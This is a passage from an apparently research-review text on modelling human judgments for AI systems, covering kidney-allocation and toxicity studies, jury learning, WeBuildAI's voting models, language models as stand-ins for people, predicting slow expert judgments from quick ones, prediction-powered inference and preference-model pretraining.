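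Interviews give some direct evidence of people changing their minds for a reason. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney decisions by several of the same researchers, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two changed their minds when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should or should not matter. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of quality of life. In Cailloux and Meinard's terms, a new argument had trumped an old one. Other participants said they needed more information, which might have changed their answers.

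If the changes in a person's answers are noise, researchers can ask again and average the answers, or use a training method that tolerates some wrong labels. If the changes reflect learning, averaging mixes her current view with one she has rejected, so the model should give recent answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a particular person's choices alone cannot show whether the changes are noise or learning, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when the choices are clear-cut or when 80–90% stability is acceptable, but not for policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation.

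### Predicting the average or the spread

Disagreement between people creates a similar problem, though it's easier to see in the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a public dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, from 0 to 4. If ratings of 1 or more count as toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

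Majority labels hide disagreement between judges. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation accounted for the judges the majority had outvoted.

The simplest alternative is to train with cross-entropy on *soft labels*, which record the share of people who gave each answer. If three raters out of five call a comment toxic, the target is 60%. With only five raters, the standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points, so the same result could easily come from a population in which 40% or 80% would call the comment toxic. Training on many similar comments averages out some of this error, but the soft label for any one comment remains a rough estimate.

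Whether the spread is worth predicting depends on why the developer asked people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that people can have when their judgments shape a language model:

- Under *extension*, they apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said that it was training its model to follow the researchers' preferences, and one of its hiring criteria was at least 75% agreement with them.
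- Under *evidence*, they provide information about something else, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive.
- Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider public.

Coyne considers a majority label adequate for extension, where disagreement is mostly noise around a single target. It can also suit evidence about facts, because a majority of many people is very likely to be right if each person is independently more likely to be right than wrong. With evidence about community standards, the developer wants to estimate the spread of opinion, which a majority label discards. Under authority, the choice depends on what is fair to those who lose. Majority rule is the usual default, especially when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some.

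A model can predict the spread of judgments perfectly without predicting who holds which view. If 40% of people would call a comment about transgender people toxic, readers can't tell from that figure whether transgender people are among them.

### Choosing whose views count

Jury learning predicts each rater's judgment separately and lets the user choose which raters' predictions to use. Gordon and colleagues adapted the kind of system used to recommend films. Their model combines a numerical summary of the comment, produced by a language model, with summaries of the rater and of the rater's groups, such as gender and political affiliation. Most raters had labelled only about 20 comments, so the model supplements their labels with what it has learned about their groups. The summary of the individual rater allows the model's predictions for that rater to differ from those for the groups.

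The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women. The software randomly picks raters who fit that make-up, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions to get the jury's verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict, along with how much the verdicts varied. The median protects against bad predictions about a few raters but not against an error that affects most of them.

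On the scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. The standard model is a weak baseline because it predicts the same rating for everyone. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which a fixed correction for each rater, up or down, greatly improved individual predictions. Some of the gain may come from learning who is harsh and who is lenient rather than what each person objects to. The new model also predicted the raters' combined verdict better, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41.

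When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they gave non-white raters 2.9 times the share they had in a large toxicity dataset, and non-binary raters 31.5 times. Their juries changed 14% of the classifications, but the new classifications are better only if the moderators had good reasons for choosing those jurors. The method can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This helps users see how easily a decision could change, but it would also help an unscrupulous user get the verdict they wanted.

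### Models that vote

A third design fits a model to each person and has the models vote on every new decision, an approach sometimes called *virtual democracy*. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose organisations for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

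Lee and colleagues recruited staff, volunteer drivers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed on factors such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they last received food. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, each person's model scores a recipient with a weighted sum of these factors. The method assumes that people choose the recipient with the higher score after normally distributed noise is added to both scores. (Bradley-Terry is very similar but uses a slightly different noise distribution.) The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but linear models were the most accurate.

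Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to each factor. Writing rules changed some people's views. One volunteer had favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their fitted models.

For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of answers to 50 new comparisons, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Results varied widely between people. One volunteer's fitted model was right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, while their handwritten rules were right 80% of the time.

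Fifteen people chose between a model fitted to their answers and one that used their own rules, and ten preferred the fitted model. One participant from a recipient organisation chose his own rules, even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

The final system contained 23 individual models. For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings. With m recipients, the first in a model's ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. The recipient with the most points overall ranks first. Participants also decided how to divide the votes among the groups, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members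 and six donors, so each staff member's model had about eight times the weight of a donor's. A dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues simulated the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under human dispatchers to 42 under the system. The typical donation went to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6%, up from 18.3%, and travelled 5.5 miles, down from 6.15.

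A random lottery scored 32 on the Gini index, so spreading the food more evenly doesn't prove that the models captured anyone's values. The combination of poorer recipients and shorter trips is better evidence, since participants had asked for both. However, the simulation only checked whether a recipient accepted that type of food and was open at the right time, and dispatchers may have had other practical reasons for their choices.

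### Averaging and voting can disagree

The models in WeBuildAI produce scores, so the system could have averaged them instead of holding a vote. Suppose that three people's models score three possible recipients out of 10:

| | Pantry | Shelter | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 |

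Averaging chooses the shelter because voter 3 strongly prefers it and the other two only slightly prefer the pantry. The Borda rule and a simple majority vote both choose the pantry because they count only the order of the options.

Averaging only works if scores mean the same thing for everyone, which fitted models do not guarantee. In a Bradley-Terry model, a person who always follows her weights gets large gaps between scores, while someone who cares just as much but follows hers less consistently gets small ones, so averaging would give consistent people more influence. Borda avoids this by ignoring the size of the gaps, but its result can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose two recipients are added that voters 1 and 2 rank last and voter 3 ranks just below the shelter. The shelter then wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed how they rank the pantry against the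 shelter.

### Language models as stand-ins

The models in WeBuildAI described each person with a few weights. A language model can use far more information about a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model long interviews with individual people and, without training it on them, had it answer as each person would. They scored its answers relative to how consistently each person repeated their own.

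If a judge gives the same answers 80% of the time when asked again, and the model matches 60% of her answers, its relative score is 60/80, or 75%. This avoids penalizing the model for her inconsistency, but the score can exceed 100%. Suppose she gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and her slips are independent. She will match her own earlier answers .9² + .1² = 82% of the time, while a model that always gives her usual answer will match them 90% of the time, for a relative score of 110%. A model that scores 100% may therefore still get some of her usual answers wrong.

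In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) trained language models to represent participants in group decisions. One could judge such a representative by whether it says what the person would have said, or by whether the group reaches the same decision as it would have with the person present. The second test is easier to pass because a representative can get one member's vote wrong without changing the group's decision, as when a group votes nine to one.

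Results for a whole population can be even more misleading. *LLM Voting* (2024) describes a test based on an experiment in which 180 people in Zurich chose among 24 city projects with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers replaced these people with 180 voters simulated by LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 Turbo. They prompted each simulated voter to consider its "personal interests", but a language model does not live in any of the city's districts, so it has to take its interests from a description or make them up. Matching the overall result would not show that the simulated voters resembled the real ones. If half of the people want a park and half want a festival, the simulated voters could split evenly too, even if each one chose the opposite of the person it replaced.

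In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of the participants' combined choices. For every group of participants, stable or not, it made more errors predicting individuals' choices than the small networks trained on one person at a time. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the result provides little evidence about them, but it shows that a model of people in general can be a poor model of each person.

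### Should a learned vote replace asking people?

Food donations are a good case for a learned vote because there are too many decisions to consult everyone. No charity could ask 23 people to rank hundreds of organisations 100 times a day, but the system in WeBuildAI produced recommendations in about five seconds. The practical alternative was a busy dispatcher who tended to remember the same few recipients. Staff also benefited from the process by learning that they disagreed about which sizes of organisation to favour, and that volunteers did not all care about travel time as much as staff had assumed. All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, though they had volunteered for the project and may have been sympathetic from the start.

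A learned vote is most often wrong when the decision is close. Suppose that three people vote on two options, and a model of each person predicts that person's vote correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all three people agree, the models' majority matches theirs 90% of the time. If they split two to one, it matches 70% of the time. Close decisions are often the ones people most want a say in. A model also represents people with unsettled views less accurately than people with firm views.

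A fitted model also cannot be persuaded. Real voters can ask for more information or listen to one another, and they can change their minds, as the kidney interviewees did when asked about their reasons. The models in WeBuildAI use only the factors that the researchers gave them. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a particular organisation love peaches and make peach pies.

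A vote among models may also have no authority over the people it affects. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and designers agree to be bound by their judgments. The food rescue participants were volunteers, all but one of them white, and did not include the people who ate the food. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for those people, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Coyne also warns that designers can seem to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping most of the control. In a learned vote, designers still choose the participants, the factors and the voting rule.

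These objections are less serious for routine decisions with a clear winner, where a learned vote seems better than one tired dispatcher. Close votes and unusual cases should go back to people, and participants should be able to correct or withdraw their models. Asking participants to repeat some of their original comparisons every few months would show whose models were out of date, much as the six repeated pairs did in the kidney studies.

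## Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The kidney surveys could ask each person hundreds of questions because a typical answer took less than ten seconds. Someone who needs five hours per answer can give only about eight a week. In 2018, Evans and colleagues tried to work around this limit by collecting a few slow judgments and many quick ones, then training models on both to predict the slow ones. They expected this to work because human thinking often resembles an algorithm that gives a rough answer early and keeps improving it. Quick judgments can also come from existing data, since sites such as YouTube and Reddit already record what people click on and like.

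By their own account, the dataset had serious limitations. Their explanation of what went wrong is the most useful part of the study.

### Two tasks against the clock

In Fermi Comparisons, the estimation task, participants judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. The angle is 142.5 degrees, so the answer is yes only if Moscow has fewer than about 105,000 people. Someone guessing in a few seconds could easily get this wrong, but a rough estimate of the angle is enough to answer correctly.

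In the political task, participants judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. One statement claimed that James Langevin had voted to spend $3 billion on a jet engine that nobody wanted. Participants could use a search engine, and PolitiFact's verdicts served as the correct answers.

In both tasks, participants gave the probability that the statement was true and tried to minimise their squared error. They answered each question three times. In the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds to reach a slow one. In the political task, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could stop early, and even the slow political judgments took at most eight minutes in total, far less than the five hours Ought had in mind.

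| | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments at all three speeds | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Slow judgments per question (approximate) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Questions answered by the median person | 5 | 5 |

The participants were volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Evans and colleagues had used paid workers in a pilot, but found it hard to design a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort. Workers could answer 50% to everything, or look up the answers to the estimation questions.

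### What the models had to predict

The study writes each judgment as h(q, u, t), the probability that person u gave for question q at stage t, where t is 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. A model's prediction of that judgment is ĥ(q, u, t). If T is the set of question-person pairs in the test, the loss is the mean squared error on the slow judgments:

(1/|T|) · Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

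The target is the person's own final answer, whether or not it was right.

The researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the training data to imitate a project that could collect only a few. "Light" masking kept the slow judgment for 10% of question-person pairs, and "heavy" masking kept it for 3%. Under heavy masking, the models had fewer than 190 slow judgments to learn from in the estimation task and about 80 at most in the political one.

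The researchers also removed the medium judgment for every pair in the test set, and the fast judgment with 80% probability. A model predicting Alice's slow answer therefore usually had no access to her quick answer to the same question and had to rely on her answers to other questions and other people's answers to this one.

They tried four kinds of model:

- *K-nearest neighbours* predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions.
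- *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) learns a short list of numbers for each person and each question, and combines the two lists to predict an answer. Like the nearest-neighbour method, it treated each person as three separate people, one for each speed.
- *Neural collaborative filtering* uses a neural network to turn learned summaries of the person and the question into a sequence of three judgments. One version forced the judgments to change in a straight line over time.
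- *Hierarchical linear regression* pools everyone's judgments of a question and fits a line to how they change over time. It uses neither the question's text nor the identity of the person.

For comparison, one baseline always predicted 50%. Two "clairvoyant" models were given the correct answers. The first predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence. The second predicted people's average judgment of true statements for every true statement, and their average judgment of false statements for every false one.

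### The results

The table gives the mean squared error in each condition, so lower is better.

| Method | Political, no masking | Political, light | Political, heavy | Estimation, no masking | Estimation, light | Estimation, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | .127 | .130 | .133 | .115 | .125 | .134 |
| SVD | .124 | .126 | .127 | .102 | .113 | .112 |
| Neural, straight line | .131 | .135 | .135 | .137 | .141 | .141 |
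| Neural | .130 | .131 | .129 | .136 | .136 | .138 |
| Hierarchical regression | .123 | .126 | .127 | .098 | .107 | .114 |
| Always 50% | .137 | .137 | .137 | .138 | .138 | .138 |
| Told the truth, full confidence | .242 | .242 | .242 | .216 | .216 | .216 |
| Told the truth, average judgment | .112 | .112 | .112 | .111 | .111 | .111 |

The fully confident clairvoyant did much worse than a constant guess because people were often unsure or wrong. Its error equals the participants' squared error against the correct answers. Always answering 50% gives an error of .25, so the slow political judgments, at .242, were barely better than that.

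Hierarchical regression was the best method overall. With no masking, its error was about 10% lower than that of always guessing 50% in the political task and 29% lower in the estimation task. In the estimation task, it also did better than the model given the truth and the average response to it. Unlike the correct answer alone, other people's answers show whether a question is easy, hard or misleading.

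In the political task, hiding nearly all the slow judgments raised the regression's error only from .123 to .127, but the regression had little advantage over guessing to begin with. The small increase is therefore weak evidence for relying on quick answers. In the estimation task, where the regression's advantage was larger, heavy masking removed 40% of it.

The best simple method ignored both the question's text and the person answering. This information helps only if people differ in ways a model can detect, or if a model can work out from the text how people will respond. Neither seems to have been true here. The neural networks, which Evans and colleagues had expected to do well, performed about as badly as the constant guess in the estimation task.

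Another problem is that the researchers drew test judgments at random from the whole dataset, so the same questions and people could appear in both training and test data. The regression depends on this overlap because it pools other people's answers to the same question. For a claim nobody has judged, it can only predict an average over past questions. The scores therefore measure how well a model fills gaps in a partly completed table, which is much easier than predicting judgments of new claims. Ought has published the data and code, so others could repeat the comparison while holding out whole questions.

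### Why the data disappointed

The quick and slow judgments were too similar. People who began at 50% often became more confident with time, but those who began confident were less likely to change. The slow judgments were more accurate on average, though by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommend tasks that need more thought and research, and where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly, giving people a reason to continue.

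*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 set of slides by Evans, gives more detail from the pilot. The pilot had 500 questions per task and collected 37,562 responses under four time limits, up to 320 seconds for estimation and 540 for politics. The average of people's quickest judgments favoured the correct answer on 59% of estimation questions, and the average of their slowest did so on 79%. For political statements, the figures were 56% and 65%. People rarely changed sides on these statements, with only 5% doing so in the last and longest period.

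In the pilot's political task, squared error tended to rise with time even as more answers fell on the correct side, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. For example, someone who favours the correct answer 65% of the time has a squared error of .25 if she always says 50%, but about .32 if she gives 95% to whichever answer she favours. A model trained on people's later judgments would learn this overconfidence.

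Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of the data, then checked how the same people did on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. This is unsurprising, since the median participant answered only five questions, whereas Goldberg had 861 ratings from every clinician.

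The answers also carried little information. Participants chose from 20 probabilities, and their slow judgments of true statements mostly fell between 60% and 100%. Evans and colleagues suggest asking for richer answers, such as a written review, though these would be harder to predict. They also suggest questions that depend partly on personal preference, because people who research a factual question well should converge on the same answer, which leaves less to learn about each person. The team tried asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were to their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

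Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from the wording which ones people would find difficult. The language models the team tried overfitted the dataset, a problem that better pretraining has since eased. Evans and colleagues proposed collecting millions of questions with mostly quick judgments, but were unsure how well this would work for predicting slow ones.

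### What a quick answer is worth

The usefulness of quick judgments is easiest to assess when the goal is to estimate an average. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 claims and wants to know the average probability of truth its experts would assign them after full research. It has a quick judgment of every claim but can research only 100, chosen at random. The quick judgments average 60% over all the claims and 58% over the 100 researched claims. The slow judgments of those 100 average 45%.

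The hundred claims seem slightly less plausible than the rest, so the organisation adds the two-point difference to 45% and estimates 47%. The quick judgments of the hundred were 13 points too high on average, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the same error is in both quick averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, although, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out, survey statisticians already had an equivalent called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the quick judgments count:

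estimate = (mean slow judgment) + λ · (mean quick judgment of all claims − mean quick judgment of the researched claims)

In the example, λ is 1. At λ = 0, the estimate does not use the quick judgments. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased at any fixed λ, even if the quick judgments are biased.

The best λ depends on ρ, the correlation between quick and slow judgments of the same claims. Let σₛ and σ_q be the standard deviations of the slow and quick judgments, and n the number of slow judgments. If quick judgments are unlimited, their overall mean has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

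(σₛ² + λ²σ_q² − 2λρσₛσ_q) / n

This variance is smallest at λ = ρσₛ/σ_q, where it equals σₛ²(1 − ρ²)/n. An average of the slow judgments alone has a variance of σₛ²/n, so n slow judgments combined with the quick ones are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) slow judgments alone. At a correlation of .8, 100 slow judgments become as precise as 100/.36, or about 278. At .5 the equivalent is about 133, and at .3 only about 110.

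Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a planning rule. If predictions explain half the variance in the slow labels (ρ² = .5), a study needs half as many slow labels. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method does better in large samples. On finer scales, adjusting with a curve instead of a single weight can do better.

Quick judgments can help even when their supply is limited. With n slow judgments and N additional quick ones, Chen and colleagues' formula replaces ρ² with ρ²N/(n + N). At a correlation of .8, 1,000 additional quick judgments make 100 slow ones worth about 239. Adding a quick judgment for each of the 100 researched claims brings the total to 1,100, which would take about nine hours at 30 seconds each. Two slow judgments would take ten hours at five hours each.

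These savings depend on several conditions. The researched claims must be a random sample of all the claims, which rules out most fact-checking archives because of how editors select claims. (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists versions of the method that can handle some non-random selection.)

High agreement between quick and slow answers also doesn't guarantee that the quick ones help predict the slow ones. Suppose 5% of claims are true, and a careless checker calls a random 5% true. The checker agrees with the expert on 90.5% of claims (.95² + .05²) and gets the overall share of true claims right, but the correlation is zero, so the checker's answers don't help predict the expert's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can happen at any level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

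With very few slow judgments, using the quick ones can make the estimate worse, because the organisation has to estimate λ from the same small set and may get it wrong. Mani and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the quick judgments help. This threshold is .10 for 100 slow judgments, which is easy to reach, but .35 for ten. They also found that confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used both to choose λ and to estimate the average.

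The noise ceiling also limits the gain. If it is .80 for an expert, 100 of her judgments can be worth at most 278. Quick judgments help less when the expert is noisier, because her slips affect the average and nobody else's answers can predict them.

### Why training a predictor is harder

A learned judge has to predict how the answer changes from one question to the next, and the overall correlation between quick and slow answers is weak evidence of whether quick answers can teach this. Suppose people guessing quickly tend to believe any claim with a precise statistic in it. If only a small share of claims contain one, quick and slow answers might correlate at .8 overall and not at all on those claims. The quick answers would then greatly improve an estimate of the average answer but barely help teach a model how an expert treats statistics.

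This follows from how models are trained. A model learns by following *gradients*, which give how much, and in which direction, each example should change its parameters. For a weighted sum trained with squared error, the gradient for one weight is 2x(ŷ − y), where x is the feature, ŷ the prediction and y the label. If x is 1 for claims with a statistic and 0 for the rest, only labels on claims with a statistic directly affect that weight. Mani and colleagues note that when prediction-powered inference estimates something more complex than an average, gradients take the place of labels. The relevant correlation is then between the gradients from quick answers and those from slow ones, and it may be high for some parameters and low for others.

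100 slow labels may not train a model as well as 278 would, for two other reasons. The formula describes only random sampling error, but a model also makes errors because it has the wrong form or lacks relevant information, and quick labels may not fix those errors. The usual guarantees also assume many labels for each parameter being estimated, and a neural network can have millions of parameters, far more than the number of slow judgments anyone has.

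A model trained only on quick answers keeps the errors people regularly make when answering quickly, and more data only reinforces them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first glance but is full of mistakes that careful research would reveal. A recommendation system trained on clicks and likes would keep suggesting it. Evans warns in his slides that optimising signals like these may work well at first but will eventually diverge from what people would want on reflection.

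A small set of slow labels can correct systematic errors in quick ones if the errors follow a simple pattern. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) studies this case for regression, with plentiful labels for a proxy and few for the real target. It assumes that the gap between the two depends on only a few features. A two-step method first learns from the proxy labels and then uses the real ones to learn the gap. Under this assumption, the method needs exponentially fewer real labels, relative to the number of features, than common alternatives such as averaging two models. A few dozen slow judgments might be enough to reveal errors that occur only on claims with statistics, but the developer needs slow judgments on every topic if the errors differ from topic to topic.

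Correcting a model for a guessed pattern instead of a measured one can make it less accurate. Language models that grade text often favour longer answers, so a developer might correct their scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of news summaries where people's quality scores also rose with length (a correlation of .79). The correction lowered the model's score for finding the best summaries from .52 to .43. It helped on another dataset, where the human judges did not share the preference for length.

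The pilot by Evans and his collaborators also compared spending most of a fixed amount of human time on the quickest judgments with dividing it more evenly between quick and slower ones. Evans concluded that giving people time to research or calculate helped the models. But the pilot's target was the correct answer rather than the person's own slow judgment, and it used only 500 questions per task, so the best mix for other tasks is still unknown.

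### Language models as the quick judge

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on combining cheap and expensive labels gets the cheap ones from language models instead of from people's quick answers. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating a model's predictions of how people will respond as possibly informative, while keeping human participants as the standard. It includes a calculation for dividing a budget between participants and predictions.

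Hullman and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast this kind of correction with the common practice of using a model in place of people once it has been shown to reproduce some human results. Replacing people is risky even when the model's average error is small, because the error may be related to what the researcher is studying. For example, a model might predict some groups of participants better than others.

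The gains for studies of human behaviour have been modest. In her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman says that the few existing demonstrations increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. With unlimited predictions, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of about .36. She attributes the small gains partly to the low noise ceiling for human behaviour. She expects larger gains when people label text, since researchers have usually worked to reduce disagreement between labellers beforehand.

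Developers can get more from a language model's judgments by keeping its uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues that recording the probability a model gives each label, instead of only its top choice, affects how much the model adds to a small set of human labels. In tests that corrected one model's grades of another, Dorner and colleagues found that probabilities consistently worked better than yes-or-no grades, the same advantage that soft targets have over hard labels.

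Adding predictions does not always help, because a model may be accurate on some kinds of question and poor on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that adding poor predictions can worsen an estimate even when good ones are available, and proposes filtering them out. Other methods adjust λ separately for each group of questions, or collect more human labels where the model is uncertain. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes several of these methods and a software library for evaluating AI systems.

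Some researchers now apply similar corrections during training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adjusts for systematic differences between an AI judge's preferences and people's when training a language model on pairs of answers. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators, combining human preferences with many cheap synthetic ones. It reports results at least as good as those from human labels alone, and much better than those from uncorrected synthetic labels. This is encouraging evidence that the approach can work for more than estimating averages. However, people can usually choose the better of two images in seconds, so the results don't show that cheap labels can replace judgments that take hours of research.

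The savings are smallest when a developer evaluates a model that is better than the available AI judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at its task, adding the judge's grades can at most double the value of the expert grades, no matter how many the judge provides. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the gain from yes-or-no grades stayed below that limit except when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. The proof also applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts. Larger savings remain possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

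## Getting more from each expert answer

Developers can supplement a small set of expert answers with cheap labels, but they can also try to learn more from each expert answer, which is otherwise only one verdict on one case. They can start with a model already trained on the subject, collect the expert's reasons as well as the verdict, train the learned judge to reason before it answers, or choose more carefully which questions to ask the expert.

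### Starting with a model that knows the subject

Goldberg's regressions started from 11 ready-made numbers, but a model that takes raw text as input has to learn what the text means as well as how the expert judges it. Expert labels are an expensive way to teach a model to understand text, so developers start with a language model already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and use the labels only to teach it how the expert judges.

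In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a step between pretraining and fine-tuning, which they called *preference model pretraining*. They trained language models of several sizes on public data showing which of two texts people preferred, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets for seven tasks, such as choosing the better summary. With 500 pairs per task, the extra step clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less from it.

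The form of the forum data also mattered. Training a model to tell good answers from bad ones worked better than training it to rank answer A above answer B. The researchers did this by turning each pair into two new ones, in which "A is good" should beat "A is bad" and "B is bad" should beat "B is good". This added about five percentage points of accuracy at 500 pairs and two at 5,000. They suggest that a model that has learned a forum's detailed ranking must unlearn it when the new judge ranks answers differently.

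In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on three smaller preference datasets. The table shows how accurately the 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer to a mathematics problem and predicted which chatbot answer a user preferred.

| Fine-tuning pairs (approximate) | Mathematics, no forum data | Mathematics, with forum data | User preference, no forum data | User preference, with forum data |
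|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 69.9% | 77.2% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 72.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

On both measures, training on forum votes and 7,000 pairs gave better results than training on 100,000 pairs without forum votes. The three datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, so this comparison can't be used to calculate how many forum votes would replace one label of another kind.

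Before any fine-tuning, training on more forum data made the models steadily better at detecting flawed answers, and made the largest model better at questions with a right answer, but it did not improve their match with people's preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible, because the models came to rely less on an answer's length while many raters still favoured long answers. Pretraining can teach a model a lot about what is correct, but the model still has to learn an expert's own standards from that expert's labels.

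### When a few rules do better than a network

A developer who already knows which facts matter may not need a large model. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) studied about 12.5 million decisions from Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should save. In each of these decisions, an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

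Their rule-based models assign a value to each type of character, such as a girl, a man or a dog. The models add up the values on each side and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference into a probability. A fuller version also has weights for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. The researchers compared these models with a neural network that received the same 42 facts about each dilemma but no rule for combining them.

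| Model | Accuracy on new decisions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One value for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six types of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network outperformed the rule-based models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. At five hours each, 100,000 expert judgments would take about 250 working years. But this network was trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model should need far fewer examples.

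The network was still useful for finding missing rules. Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas that it predicted well and the rule-based model predicted badly. In one, the car had to swerve and hit a cat crossing legally to save a pregnant woman crossing illegally. Players saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the rule-based model predicted only 41% because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed her value. They then added a feature for dilemmas between humans and animals, along with five similar features, and the rule-based model predicted almost as well as the network.

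Something similar might work for slow judgments. A developer could use many quick answers to learn which features matter, then a few expert answers to set the weight of each feature. This would fail if experts considered features that people answering quickly never noticed. It also requires a list of facts about each case, which is easy to make for a game but difficult for a political claim.

### How much more labels help

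Extra labels usually bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a reward model can improve another model's answers when it has learned from M comparisons. They prove that the average improvement is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, p is the chance that an answer in the dataset is relevant to a given question, and K limits how far training may move the other model from its starting point. The logarithm appears because the task resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best draw improves slowly as their number grows.

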